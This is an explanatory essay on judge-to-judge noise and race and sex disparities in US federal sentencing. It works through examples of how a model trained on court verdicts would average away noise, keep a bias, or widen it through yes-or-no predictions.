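# Noise and demographic bias in court outcomes, and what an AI trained on verdicts would learn from them

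## What an AI learns when it is trained on verdicts

A machine learning model learns from examples, each of which pairs an input with a label, the answer the model should learn to give. Court records contain an enormous number of such pairs, because each decision attaches an official answer to a set of facts: guilty or not guilty, a sentence of so many months, bail granted or refused, custody to one parent, asylum or deportation. Here, "verdict" means any of these decisions. A verdict-trained AI is a model whose labels are what courts decided, whether or not the law or justice required it.

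Court decisions have known flaws as training labels. Similar cases end differently depending on which judge hears them. Outcomes differ by race and sex in ways the law may not justify, and some researchers have argued that legally irrelevant circumstances, such as the time of day, also affect them. The extent to which a model learns these flaws depends partly on the kind of flaw and partly on the arithmetic of training, which is simple enough to work out by hand.

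### Why anyone would use court decisions

The idea comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to. Developers mostly steer their models with documents they write themselves and with ratings from people or other models. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey an alternative, which is to design AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Their main argument is that law has more legitimacy. A private company writes its model's specification largely out of public view, whereas in a democracy law is made through public procedures, courts often have to give reasons, and real disputes have tested the rules in far more detail than a developer's list of principles. They present legal alignment only as a minimum standard, since much of ethics falls outside the law.

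Most of that programme is about obeying rules and borrowing lawyers' methods of interpretation, which doesn't require verdicts as labels. But developers already train large models on text that includes case law, and Kolt and colleagues list judicial opinions among the resources that developers could add. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, draws a closer parallel, arguing that precedent plays the same role for a judge as training data does for a model, because both the judge and the model extrapolate from a pattern of past answers to a new case.

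The closest thing to a proposal for training AI on verdicts is *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023). It argues that courts give law an authoritative way to settle disagreement, which surveys, volunteers' ratings of ethical scenarios and developers' own beliefs all lack. Nay places the project in the tradition of Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge who described law as a prediction of what courts will do. On the strictest reading of Holmes, a model that predicts courts well has learned the law.

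Nay's *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) shows what such labels look like. A fiduciary is someone who must act in another person's interest, such as a trustee or an investment adviser. Nay started with more than 18,000 US opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of this duty, kept the 1,000 that discussed it most, and had an OpenAI language model rewrite each one as a series of steps. Each step contained a state of the world, an action, and a "legal reward" that was positive, negative or unsure, depending on how the court had judged the action. Just over 500 opinions passed a quality filter. The best model he tested correctly predicted whether the reward was positive or negative 78% of the time, compared with about 50% for always giving the same answer.

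He used these labels as a test and proposed them for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. His reason was that ordinary human raters have biases and cognitive limits that corrupt their feedback. They do, but judges are human raters too. Judges have more training and have to explain their decisions, which may help, but measuring how much would take evidence beyond their written opinions.

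### Three things a legal label could record

A developer who wants an AI to judge conduct as the law does has at least three targets to choose from:

- The actual verdict is whatever the court decided.
- The doctrinal standard is the outcome that a correct application of existing rules and precedents would give.
- The idealised standard is the outcome that the law would give if someone interpreted or reformed it in its best light.

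Legal philosophers dispute how far the last two differ. Ronald Dworkin, for example, thought that working out what the law is already involves reading it in its best light. For training purposes, though, they need different labels.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes training models on legal doctrine. It would translate law into a formal language so that a proof-checking program can score a model's legal reasoning, and would use that score as the reward. The test cases come from legal commentary and worked examples, not from judges' decisions in live cases.

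Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, score models against court judgments. They collected 24,406 judgments of Korean district courts in civil and administrative cases. A model gets the facts and the claim and has to predict the order. Five of the ten points are for matching the court's final order, and the other five are for finding the issues the court dealt with and reaching the same conclusions on them. Lee and colleagues first filtered out cases in which the law leaves the order to the judge's discretion; their example is a prison term that may lie anywhere between six months and two years. The filter makes the labels cleaner by removing the decisions in which judges have the most room to differ. Sentencing, bail and custody depend largely on discretion, so the same filter would leave little data for a model in those areas.

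Verdicts can depart from legal doctrine even where the law is fairly clear. *Judge AI* (2026) tested a large language model on case materials that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to human judges. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges had. If its developers had successfully trained it to decide as those judges did, it would have followed the law less accurately.

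### Predicting the court and predicting the defendant

Public argument about algorithms in court has mostly concerned risk assessment tools. The best known is COMPAS, a commercial product that scores defendants in the United States. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) explains that such tools predict a later event in the defendant's life: rearrest, failure to appear in court, or a new conviction. A model trained on verdicts instead predicts what the judge will do.

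If a risk tool rates someone as dangerous and that person stays out of trouble for years, the record eventually counts against the tool. The record is imperfect, because police choose whom to arrest and nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done on release. A model trained on verdicts has no such later check. If the court made a mistake and the model reproduces it, the model's prediction is scored as correct.

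Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, built a model that predicts the court. Their data are 2,533 criminal cases, with 19,459 hearings and other proceedings, from a mid-sized US city. After each proceeding the model predicts which of twenty outcomes will occur at the next one, among them bond set, charges refused, a guilty plea and a jail sentence. It reached an F1 score of 0.57, against 0.18 for guessing by overall frequency. (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect; the scoring told the model how many outcomes to name each time, which flatters the figure.)

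They then changed one fact about a defendant at a time and measured how much the predicted probabilities moved. Changing the number of prior cases moved them by 0.0032 on average, age by 0.0017, and race by 0.0009. The model gave Black defendants higher probabilities of having a public defender and of a finding of probable cause.

The small figure for race may understate how much race affects the predictions, because the test holds everything else fixed, including the defendant's prior cases and the clerk's notes. If policing or earlier court decisions gave Black defendants longer records, that difference affects the prediction through the record, and the test counts it under prior cases. A recorded feature that carries information about race in this way is called a proxy. Rosen and Culotta also did not measure whether the model's error rates differ between groups, a limit they acknowledge.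 They intend the model for auditing courts, where copying a court's habits, including bad ones, is useful, and they write that nobody should use it to decide or influence a case.

### Bias and noise

The standard terms for these flaws, bias and noise, come from *Noise* (2021) by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Bias is deviation from a stated standard in the same direction for a given kind of case or person. Noise is variation between decisions in cases that courts should decide alike.

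Noise comes in three kinds. Level noise is a difference in judges' average severity, as when one judge gives longer sentences overall than another. Pattern noise is a difference in which kinds of case judges treat most harshly, as when one is hard on drug offences and lenient on fraud and another does the opposite. Occasion noise is variation within one judge, who might give a different sentence in the same case on another day.

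A short identity ties bias and noise together. Take the error in each decision, meaning the sentence given minus the right sentence. The average error is the bias, and the standard deviation of the errors around that average is the noise. Then

$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$

Each error is the average error, or bias, plus a remainder, which is the noise. Squaring the errors and averaging them gives the bias squared plus the average squared remainder. The cross term drops out because the remainders average zero. Cutting noise by a given amount therefore improves accuracy, measured by mean squared error, just as much in a biased court as in an unbiased one.

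Noise is easier to measure than bias because one doesn't need to know the right answer. When several judges sentence from the same file, the spread of their sentences is noise, whatever the sentence should have been. If everyone agreed that the right sentence for some offence was 20 months instead of 24, every estimate of bias would shift by 4 months, but the estimates of noise would not change. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare this to looking at a shooting target from behind, where one can see how scattered the holes are but not where the bullseye is.

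Like noise, a gap between the sentences given to two groups of defendants can be seen without knowing what the right sentence is. But to call the gap a bias, we need a standard by which the two groups' cases deserved the same treatment. To say whether one group is sentenced too harshly or the other too leniently, we also have to know the right sentence.

### What the model averages away and what it keeps

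Developers often fit a model that predicts a number, such as months in prison, by squared error, which means minimizing the average squared gap between prediction and label. Suppose several cases have identical inputs but ended in different sentences. The model has to give them all the same prediction. Its average squared gap on these cases is then the squared distance from that prediction to the average sentence, plus the variance of the sentences. (This is the error identity again, with the prediction in place of the right answer.) The prediction doesn't affect the variance, so the best prediction is the average sentence, and the model learns to predict that average for each set of inputs.

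An invented example shows how that affects noise and bias. The right sentence for a certain offence is 24 months for every defendant. Cases are split equally and at random between two judges. Judge A adds 6 months to the right sentence and judge B subtracts 6. Each judge's sentences also vary from day to day, with a standard deviation of 3 months, and both judges add 4 months for defendants from group 2.

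| | Group 1, months | Group 2, months | Mean squared error, group 1 | Mean squared error, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right sentence | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| The two judges | 30 (A), 18 (B) | 34 (A), 22 (B) | 45 | 61 |
| Model without the judge's name | 24 | 28 | 0 | 16 |
| Model with the judge's name | 30 (A), 18 (B) | 34 (A), 22 (B) | 36 | 52 |

The judges' squared noise is 6² + 3² = 45, and sentences for group 2 also have a squared bias of 4² = 16. A model that is given the defendant's group but not the judge's name predicts 24 months for group 1 and 28 for group 2, which removes the noise but keeps the full 4-month bias.

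This model's overall error is much lower than the court's, but it is not better than every judge for every defendant. In group 2, judge B's leniency happens to cancel most of the penalty, so B's mean squared error there is 13, compared with the model's 16. The human judges' sentences also had a scatter of nearly 7 months, which could by chance offset the 4-month penalty for a group 2 defendant, whereas the model adds those 4 months every time.

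If the model's inputs include the judge's name, it reproduces each judge's typical decisions. It averages over each judge's day-to-day variation, which removes occasion noise but keeps the 12-month difference between judges A and B.

The example favors the unnamed model, which predicts 24 for group 1 only because A and B err by equal amounts in opposite directions and hear equal numbers of cases. If A heard three quarters of them, the predictions would be 27 and 31. Whether an average of judges is neutral is a separate question.

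Now suppose that only judge A is biased, and by 8 months. In group 2, A gives 38 months on average and B gives 18, so the average is 28, the same as before. The model without the judge's name still adds 4 months for everyone in group 2, including the half who would have come before B and received no extra time. Its predictions are the same whether both judges share a mild bias or one judge is badly biased. A model with the judge's name would add 8 months for group 2 defendants who come before A and none for those who come before B, which is more useful to an auditor but worse for the defendants assigned to A.

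Muhlenbach, Nguyen Phuoc and Sayn (2020), in *Predicting Court Decisions for Alimony*, trained a model to predict whether French courts would grant alimony in divorce cases. The most important input by far was which court heard the case, which scored 107.1 on their measure of importance, compared with 33.7 for the next input, the lump sum requested. The measure tends to favour inputs with many possible values, such as the court, so it may exaggerate this lead. They then removed the court from the inputs, reasoning that the law should be the same throughout France, and the remaining fourteen variables still gave 99.89% accuracy.

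Muhlenbach and colleagues concluded that the court was not needed as a model input. This result is hard to interpret because in more than half of the usable cases the spouses had already agreed on an amount, which judges approved over 99% of the time. In any case, removing the court from the inputs leaves its influence in the labels. Unless other inputs act as a proxy for the court, the model predicts roughly what an average French court would decide, including any bias the courts share. The researchers expect models trained on biased decisions to carry the same biases.

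### Yes-or-no predictions can widen a gap

Averaging keeps a bias at its original size. In the sentencing example, the judges added 4 months and so did the model. But many verdicts are yes or no, and a model trained on those can be more biased than the courts it learned from. Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems might magnify existing legal biases as well as mirror them.

Suppose courts release 55% of defendants in one group and 45% in another, and a developer trains a classifier whose only input is the group. Under the usual training objective for yes-or-no labels, the model's predicted probability approaches the share of yes answers among similar cases. Its predictions therefore match the courts' release rates, 0.55 for the first group and 0.45 for the second. But if someone turns those probabilities into decisions with the usual cutoff of one half, the classifier predicts release for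 everyone in the first group and no one in the second, which widens the gap from 10 percentage points to 100.

The rule agrees with the courts in 55% of cases, and no other rule based on the group alone does better, so it is not a malfunction. Deciding cases at random, at the courts' own rates for each group, would agree with them only 50.5% of the time. A developer who chooses the model that predicts verdicts most accurately will therefore choose the one with the extreme gap.

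Real models have more inputs, which limits the amplification to cases near the cutoff. If the facts of a case put the probability of release at 95%, shifting it a few points for group membership doesn't change the predicted outcome. Cases fall near the cutoff when courts have split on similar ones, so the model amplifies the group difference most where the judges were noisiest.

Risk tools also tend toward the more common answer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate. They treat the choice of cutoff as a normative question that data cannot settle. Some of Rosen and Culotta's results seem to fit this pattern. Their model scored 0.74 on "bond set", which appears 3,703 times in the records, and 0.17 on "bond not set", which appears 991 times, though rare outcomes are harder to learn for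 other reasons too.

A developer can avoid the amplification by reporting the probability and leaving the decision to someone else, who then has to pick a cutoff. Releasing defendants randomly at the learned rates would bring the gap back down to 10 points, but it would also bring back noise, since identical defendants would again get different results. Separate cutoffs for the two groups could close the gap, but someone would first have to decide whether the 10 points were a bias at all.

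## Judge-to-judge differences in US federal sentencing

The invented judges A and B gave sentences that differed by 12 months for the same crime. The most direct way to find out how much real judges differ is to give many of them the same case. In 1974 the federal trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed to take part in such an experiment.

### Fifty judges and the same files

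*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) covered fifty judges, including all 43 on active duty. Over six weeks, each judge received up to thirty presentence reports (the files probation officers prepare on a defendant's crime, record and background) and sent back a sentence for each. The first twenty reports came from real cases, and the organizers had asked for ones that a judge wouldn't find unusual.

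In one case, from a category that covered extortion and racketeering, the most lenient judge gave 3 years in prison and the most severe gave 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Neither sentence was an outlier, since 12 of the 45 sentences that Partridge and Eldridge could rank were for 15 years or more and another 12 were for 8 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison. They still disagreed in 12 cases when the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each were excluded.

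The experiment found much more pattern noise than level noise. Nearly every judge was severe in some cases and lenient in others, compared with colleagues who had read the same file, and a handful of unusually harsh judges didn't cause most of the differences. *Presentencing, Inter-Judge, and Regional Disparity*, a later review by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, mentions judges who were lenient with drug traffickers and harsh with white-collar offenders, and others who did the reverse. But some of the apparent pattern noise may be occasion noise, because each judge sentenced each file only once, so nobody can separate a judge's settled views from the mood of the day.

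Partridge and Eldridge found no sign that judges with more experience on the bench agreed more about sentences. Judges in the Eastern District of New York, who routinely discussed real sentences with two colleagues before deciding, also disagreed widely when they sentenced the study's files alone.

The study's obvious weakness is that the sentences were hypothetical. The judges probably took less care than usual, and a few of their sentences weren't lawful. Partridge and Eldridge therefore looked separately at judges with at least five years' service and at eight offences that nearly all of them knew well, and found about the same amount of disagreement.

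Parole is a harder problem because in 1974 a parole board decided when most prisoners left. In the extortion case, sentences ranged from 3 to 20 years, but the time before the defendant could first seek parole ranged only from 1 year to 6 years and 8 months. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, cite a scholar who led a reanalysis of the data and concluded that much of the apparent difference came from judges' different assumptions about how long the defendant would serve. Those assumptions could explain a good part of the gap between long sentences, but not the disagreement over prison or probation.

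### What random assignment can isolate

Records of real sentences avoid the artificial setting, but no two judges sentence the same defendant. One judge's sentences may be longer because that judge had more serious cases.

Many courthouses assign cases to judges at random, which makes the judges' sentences comparable. Clerks have drawn judges' names from shuffled cards or from sealed envelopes in a spinning drum, and many now use software. Apart from chance, each judge in the courthouse gets the same mix of crimes, criminal records and prosecutors. If one judge's sentences average 37 months and a colleague's average 33, the first judge is harsher, and researchers can tell this without deciding which facts about the defendants should have mattered.

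Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999) acknowledge in *The Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* that the method can't tell whether the sentence in any single case was wrong, or directly measure disparity that prosecutors create. For example, one prosecutor might charge a defendant with a crime that carries a ten-year minimum where another would settle for a charge that carries five years. When courts assign cases to judges at random, these choices affect each judge's cases about equally, so a comparison between judges doesn't reveal them. But they still affect the sentences, so a model trained on those sentences would learn from them.

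Comparing averages also misses most pattern noise, because two judges with opposite habits can have the same average. Hofer and colleagues call the difference in averages the "tip of the iceberg" of the differences that would appear if judges sentenced identical cases. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre at Syracuse University that obtains court records and publishes them by judge, gives a real example in *Seeing Justice Done*. In 2018, Judge Ellis of the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, sentenced 73 defendants to an average of 90.6 months, far more than his colleagues did, but his average for the eleven white-collar offenders among them was the lowest on that bench. Eleven is a small number, but TRAC found a similar pattern over five years.

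### The Sentencing Guidelines

The 1974 results helped persuade Congress to act. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 set up the Sentencing Commission, whose Guidelines took effect in November 1987. A judge scores the offence on a scale of 43 levels and puts the defendant's criminal history into one of six categories. Each of the 258 combinations has a range of months, and the top exceeds the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater. Judges could go outside the range only for limited reasons. Congress abolished federal parole at the same time.

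Anderson and colleagues tested whether this brought judges' sentences closer together, using 77,201 cases from 26 court offices between 1981 and 1993. To check that the offices assigned cases at random, they interviewed clerks and tested whether each judge had received a similar share of drug, violent and fraud cases. They excluded about a quarter of all federal cases because the offices handling them didn't seem to use random assignment consistently. They counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero because courts randomly assign all cases, not only those that end in conviction.

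Anderson and colleagues also had to allow for chance, which makes even identical judges look different when each has a limited number of cases. In 1986–87, the raw difference between two judges in the same office averaged about 31% of the mean sentence. When they randomly assigned the cases to imaginary, identical judges, the difference was still about 24%. Using a statistical model that corrects for this, they estimated the true difference between two typical judges in 1986–87 at 17%, or 4.9 months. For 1988–93, under the Guidelines, the estimate was 11%, or 3.9 months.

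That is a fall of about a third in percentage terms but only a fifth in months, because sentences grew longer over the same period. The Guidelines may not have caused all of the fall, because disparity had started to decline before they took effect, and from the mid-1980s Congress was also passing laws with high mandatory minimum sentences.

Hofer and colleagues reached a similar result using a different method. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, reports that they found the judge's identity accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% in 1994–95. These shares look very small compared with the 1974 results, partly because most variation in sentences comes from differences between crimes, and partly because the shares leave out pattern noise.

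### Booker and after

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory Guidelines violated the right to a jury trial and made them advisory, though judges must still consider them. Two years later, in *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, the Court told appeals courts to defer more to trial judges and allowed trial judges to depart from a guideline when they disagreed with its policy.

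Ryan Scott studied how ten judges in the Boston courthouse sentenced defendants afterward. According to Yang's summary, the judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled, and in cases without a mandatory minimum, the average sentences of the lenient and harsh judges came to differ by more than two years. Some judges went below the guideline range about as often as before, in around 16% of cases, while others raised their rate to as much as 53%.

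Ten judges in one building may not be representative, so Yang studied the whole country, matching more than 600,000 defendants from 2000 to 2009 with the judges who sentenced them. The published version, Yang (2014), covers almost 400,000. In the working paper, a defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average got an extra 2.6 months before *Booker* and 5.3 months after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*. Judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never sentenced under mandatory Guidelines, departed from the recommended range more often than judges appointed earlier. If they continue to do so, disparity should rise as the earlier appointees retire.

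Yang also found that leaving out cases with mandatory minimum charges cut the measured disparity almost in half. If prosecutors always chose the charges before the court randomly assigned a judge, those charges would be spread evenly among judges and would tend to make their sentences look more alike. But prosecutors can file a new indictment once they know who the judge is. Some of the measured disparity may therefore come from how prosecutors react to different judges.

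The most careful official study is the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019), which covers 143,589 cases and 413 judges in 30 cities from 2005 to 2017. For each case, the Commission calculated how far the sentence was above or below the bottom of the guideline range, as a percentage. It then compared each judge's average with the city's average. It left out cases in which a mandatory minimum overrode the range and those in which the judge went below the range because the defendant had helped prosecutors or joined a fast-track programme, which left about half of the cities' cases.

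The U.S. Sentencing Commission reports that the spread between judges in a city averaged 18.2 percentage points from *Booker* to *Gall*, 23.7 from *Gall* to 2011, and 27.6 from 2011 to 2017. For a crime with a guideline minimum of 100 months, a spread of 27.6 points is more than two years. The spread grew in 25 of the 30 cities between the first period and the last. It depends heavily on the two most extreme judges, but the standard deviation also rose, from 5.8 to 8.3. The study starts on the day of the *Booker* decision, so it can't show how much closer judges were under mandatory Guidelines.

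TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, from 2021, is larger and cruder. It compares the median prison sentences of 873 judges in 159 courthouses, who sentenced 301,326 defendants from 2016 to 2020. In half of the courthouses the harshest and most lenient judges' medians were at least 16 months apart. In seven courthouses they were identical, and in five the gap was more than 60 months. Five of the largest courthouses show the range:

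| Courthouse | Judges | Lowest median, months | Middle judge's median, months | Highest median, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 23 | 0 | 30 | 64 |
| Manhattan | 33 | 0 | 24 | 45 |
| Chicago | 22 | 24 | 33.3 | 52.5 |
| San Diego | 16 | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| Miami | 12 | 21 | 27.3 | 37 |

These gaps probably exaggerate the real differences. The gap between the harshest and most lenient judges tends to grow with the number of judges, and some judges in the study had sentenced as few as 50 defendants. Chance must therefore account for part of the gap, as it did in the raw figures of Anderson and colleagues. TRAC also warns that courthouses don't always assign cases at random. An earlier TRAC report, *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations Documented In Federal Sentencing*, compared sentences for one type of crime at a time and still found wide gaps. Between 2007 and 2011, judges' median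 drug sentences ranged from 60 to 160 months in the Northern District of Texas, though only from 52 to 64 months in Minnesota.

Newer official figures don't show whether the trend has continued, because the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Federal Sentencing Statistics* (2026) breaks down sentences by district, circuit and state, but not by judge.

### Whether variation is error

Differences between judges' sentences don't prove that any judge made a mistake, because judges rank the purposes of sentencing differently. These purposes include proportionate punishment, deterrence and incapacitation, which means keeping dangerous people away from the public. The Sentencing Commission's review cites a 1981 study of 264 federal judges by Forst and Wellford, in which those who cared most about deterrence and incapacitation gave hypothetical defendants sentences at least ten months longer on average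 than the others. People also disagree about which facts matter. Hofer and colleagues give the example of an offender who looks after young children. Many would see that as a good reason to avoid prison, but a childless offender guilty of the same crime might call the difference in treatment unfair.

Uniformity can also be unfair, because a rule that ignores a relevant difference gives the same sentence to people who deserve different ones. This reduces measured disagreement between judges, so it looks like an improvement. Anderson and colleagues accept that the Guidelines may have caused some "unwarranted uniformity". Stephen Trott, as a Justice Department official in 1987, urged the Commission to leave judges little discretion. By 1994 he was a judge himself, and he wrote that the cure was worse than the disease. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of federal trial judges thought the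 advisory system served the purposes of sentencing best and 3% preferred the mandatory one, although one would expect judges to like discretion.

Sentences may have become more accurate since 2005 even though disparity grew. After the 30-city study came out, the legal news service Law360 quoted one commentator who said the disparity generally came from judges trying to be more lenient than overly severe guidelines. Suppose the right sentence for some crime is 30 months, but the mandatory guideline is 40 and every judge follows it. There is no noise, the bias is 10 months, and the mean squared error is 100. Then the guideline becomes advisory, and half of the judges drop to 30. The average is now 35, so the bias and the noise are both 5 months. The judges disagree more, but the mean squared error falls to 25 + 25 = 50. If the right sentence had been 40, the same change would have increased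 the error. We can't tell from sentencing records which of these happened.

Critics object, however, that a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on chance. Robert Jackson, then US Attorney General, wrote in 1940 that it was repugnant to justice for punishment to depend on the personality of the judge who happened to get the case. Marvin Frankel, the federal judge who helped organize the 1974 experiment, called judges' range of choice "terrifying and intolerable" in a society that claims to follow the rule of law.

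When cases are assigned at random, two judges with the same priorities should give similar sentences on average. This holds even if they use their discretion to fit each sentence to the individual, as defenders of discretion often say they need to, because doing so raises some sentences and lowers others. If the judges' averages differ by more than chance allows, their priorities probably differ, and a defendant's sentence depends on which judge was assigned. A legal system that wants deterrence to count for more could tell all its judges so. This seems to me a convincing case for setting common priorities, but it leaves open how severe the common standard should be.

 

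Part of the dispute is about how many right answers a case has. If the extortion defendant of 1974 deserved one particular prison term, at least one judge was wrong by 8.5 years or more. But under the law at the time, any sentence within the statutory limits was lawful, and appeal courts hardly ever reviewed it, so sentences of 3 years and 20 years could both be legally correct. The mandatory Guidelines reduced the legally correct sentences to a narrow range, and *Booker* widened it again, so the same spread of sentences can be error in one decade and lawful discretion in another.

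### What a model would learn from these records

A model that isn't given the judge's name averages over the judges in its training data, which removes noise only if there are enough of them. The offices that Anderson and colleagues studied had between 2 and 21 judges. Suppose each courthouse draws its judges at random from a pool whose average severity has a standard deviation of 5.3 months between judges, Yang's figure for the years after *Gall*. The average severity of a two-judge courthouse then has a standard deviation of 5.3/√2, or 3.7 months, around the pool's average, compared with 1.2 months for a courthouse with 21 judges. A model trained on the two-judge courthouse would learn any deviation of those judges' average from the pool's as a constant bias and apply it to every defendant.

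Averaging also gives odd results when judges disagree about whether to impose prison at all. In the 1974 case about stolen securities, more than half of the 46 ranked sentences involved no prison, but at least twelve were for six months or more, and one was for three years. A model trained to minimize squared error in months of prison would predict at least two months, although most judges chose none.

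Training on data from many courthouses includes more judges but also mixes local practices. In TRAC's figures, the middle judge's median sentence was 12 months in San Diego and 33 in Chicago. Much of that gap presumably reflects different crimes, which a model can take into account if its inputs describe them well, but some of it may have other causes. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inter-District Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* found that outcomes still depend at least partly on the district, and that differences between districts grew after *Booker*.

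The year of sentencing matters at least as much as the judge. In Anderson and colleagues' sample, the average sentence rose from 24 months in 1982–83 to 38 months in 1992–93, counting acquittals and dismissals as zero. That 14-month rise is nearly three times the difference they found between two typical judges in 1986–87. Changes in the cases may explain some of the rise, but new laws and the Guidelines also changed how judges handled them.

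The Guidelines also made sentences much easier to predict. According to the Sentencing Commission's review, researchers could typically explain 30 to 40% of the variation in sentences before the Guidelines and over 80% under them, mainly because the Guidelines list most of the factors that decide a sentence and the Commission records them. A model trained on cases from the 1990s would mostly learn the Commission's sentencing table, so high accuracy would not be evidence that the table was fair.

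A model trained on sentences from after *Booker* would learn the table plus the average departure from it. In the example with the 40-month guideline, a model would predict 40 months if trained on the years when the guidelines were mandatory, and 35 if trained on the years when they were advisory. If it were trained on equal numbers of cases from both periods, without their dates, it would predict 37.5 months, which wasn't the average in either period. Adding the date to the inputs fixes this, but whoever uses the model then has to choose which year's courts it should imitate.

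## Race and sex gaps in criminal court outcomes

In 2008 and 2009 the average federal sentence in the United States was 55 months for white defendants and 90 months for Black defendants, according to official figures that Rehavi and Starr (2014) quote in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*. The two groups differed in their crimes and criminal records, which the law requires judges to consider, so the 35-month gap doesn't show how much time judges added because of race. Researchers therefore compare defendants whose cases were otherwise alike, and the size of the gap they find depends heavily on what they count as alike.

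Rehavi and Starr give the example of a burglar with a gun in his car. A prosecutor can charge the gun under a law that adds five years to the sentence, or can "swallow the gun" and charge only the burglary. Suppose 100 men from each of two groups commit exactly this crime, and prosecutors charge the gun against 10 men in group 1 and 20 in group 2. Judges give every man 18 months for the burglary and add the five years if the gun was charged. The average sentence is then 24 months in group 1 and 30 in group 2. A researcher who compares men who did the same thing finds a 6-month gap, while one who compares men with the same charges finds no gap.

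Criminal records raise the same problem. If heavier policing has given one group longer records, comparing defendants with equal records hides that bias.

Ignoring charges and records doesn't solve the problem either. If one group really did commit more serious crimes, the gap would then include differences that the law requires.

### From arrest to sentence

Rehavi and Starr linked the records of the US Marshals, prosecutors, courts and the Sentencing Commission for 36,659 Black and white men, all US citizens, whose cases reached federal prosecutors between 2006 and 2008. They tried to measure each man's conduct in a way that prosecutors' decisions could not affect, so they used the offence recorded at arrest, sorted into 134 categories. They recorded a sentence of zero for men who escaped charges, conviction or prison. The main analysis left out drug cases because the charging records don't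 give the quantity of drugs.

The average gap shrank as they held more things constant:

| What Rehavi and Starr held constant | Black–white gap, months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.8 |
| Arrest offence, and whether the case had several suspects | 14.5 |
| Those, plus criminal record | 9.6 |
| Those, plus age, education and court district | 6.9 |
| Those, plus whether the first charges carried a mandatory minimum | 3.8 |

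Legally relevant differences explain most of the raw gap. For example, 45% of the white men were in the lowest of the six criminal history categories, compared with 20% of the Black men. With everything in the fourth row held constant, Black men's sentences were still roughly 9% longer than white men's. In a broader sample that included drug cases, they were nearly 13% longer.

Much of the remaining gap came from prosecutors' decisions about whether to bring a charge with a mandatory minimum sentence. They brought one against 7.5% of the white men and, Rehavi and Starr estimate, 12.4% of comparable Black men. Holding that decision constant removes 45% of the 6.9-month average gap and about half of the percentage gap at the median. The true share may be larger, because the charging records were often ambiguous and Rehavi and Starr assumed there was no minimum whenever they were unsure. When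 they used the Sentencing Commission's more reliable record of whether a minimum applied at sentencing, the average gap fell to 1.3 months, a difference that could be due to chance.

This gap doesn't prove that prosecutors discriminated, because some of the Black men may have committed worse versions of the same offence in ways the arrest code doesn't show. Rehavi and Starr checked for this using officers' written notes, which mention details such as weapons and child victims, and the gap barely changed. It also didn't shrink when they accounted for poverty in the defendant's county or for whether the court had appointed his lawyer.

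The arrest offence may also reflect police bias. The table understates the gap if officers record more serious offences for Black suspects than for white suspects who did the same thing, and overstates it if they record less serious ones. Rehavi and Starr think an understatement is more likely, given other research on policing, but they can't test this with their data.

Whether to hold the district constant is harder to decide. Doing so accounts for most of the drop from 9.6 months to 6.9, because Black men were more often arrested in districts where sentences are severe for everyone. If the question is whether a judge treats two defendants differently, the district should be held constant. But Rehavi and Starr point out that sentences in some districts may have become severe partly because of the race of the people arrested there, and if so, holding the district constant hides part of the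 effect of race.

### Men and women

The gap between men and women is much larger. *Estimating Gender Disparities in Federal Criminal Cases* (Starr, 2012) compared men and women with the same arrest offence, criminal record and other characteristics known before charging. Men's sentences were more than 60% longer on average, and convicted women were twice as likely as convicted men to avoid prison. The published version (Starr, 2015) attributes most of the unexplained gap to charging, plea bargaining and fact-finding before sentencing.

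Some of this gap may have legitimate causes that the data don't record well. Women may more often play a minor part in a joint crime, for instance, or be the only person looking after a child. A minor part in the crime is plainly relevant under the Guidelines. People disagree about whether caring for a child should matter, and for many years family responsibilities were not ordinarily relevant under the Guidelines. Leniency toward a sole caregiver could therefore be a bias by the Guidelines' standard even if it is good sentencing by another standard.

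### The Sentencing Commission's figures

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023) covers 309,411 people sentenced in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. It controls for the recommended guideline sentence, whether a mandatory minimum applied, and other factors. Prosecutors have already made their charging decisions by the time of sentencing.

On this comparison, Black men received sentences 13.4% longer than white men, and Hispanic men 11.2% longer. Women's sentences were 29.2% shorter than men's, which makes men's about 41% longer than women's, still well below Starr's figure. The two studies cover different years and cases, but one would expect a smaller gap here if much of the sex gap arises before sentencing.

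The Commission also separated the decision to imprison someone from the length of the prison term. Black men's odds of getting probation alone were 23.4% lower than white men's. Among men sentenced to prison, Black men's terms were only 4.7% longer than white men's, and among terms over five years, Black men's were about 1% shorter.

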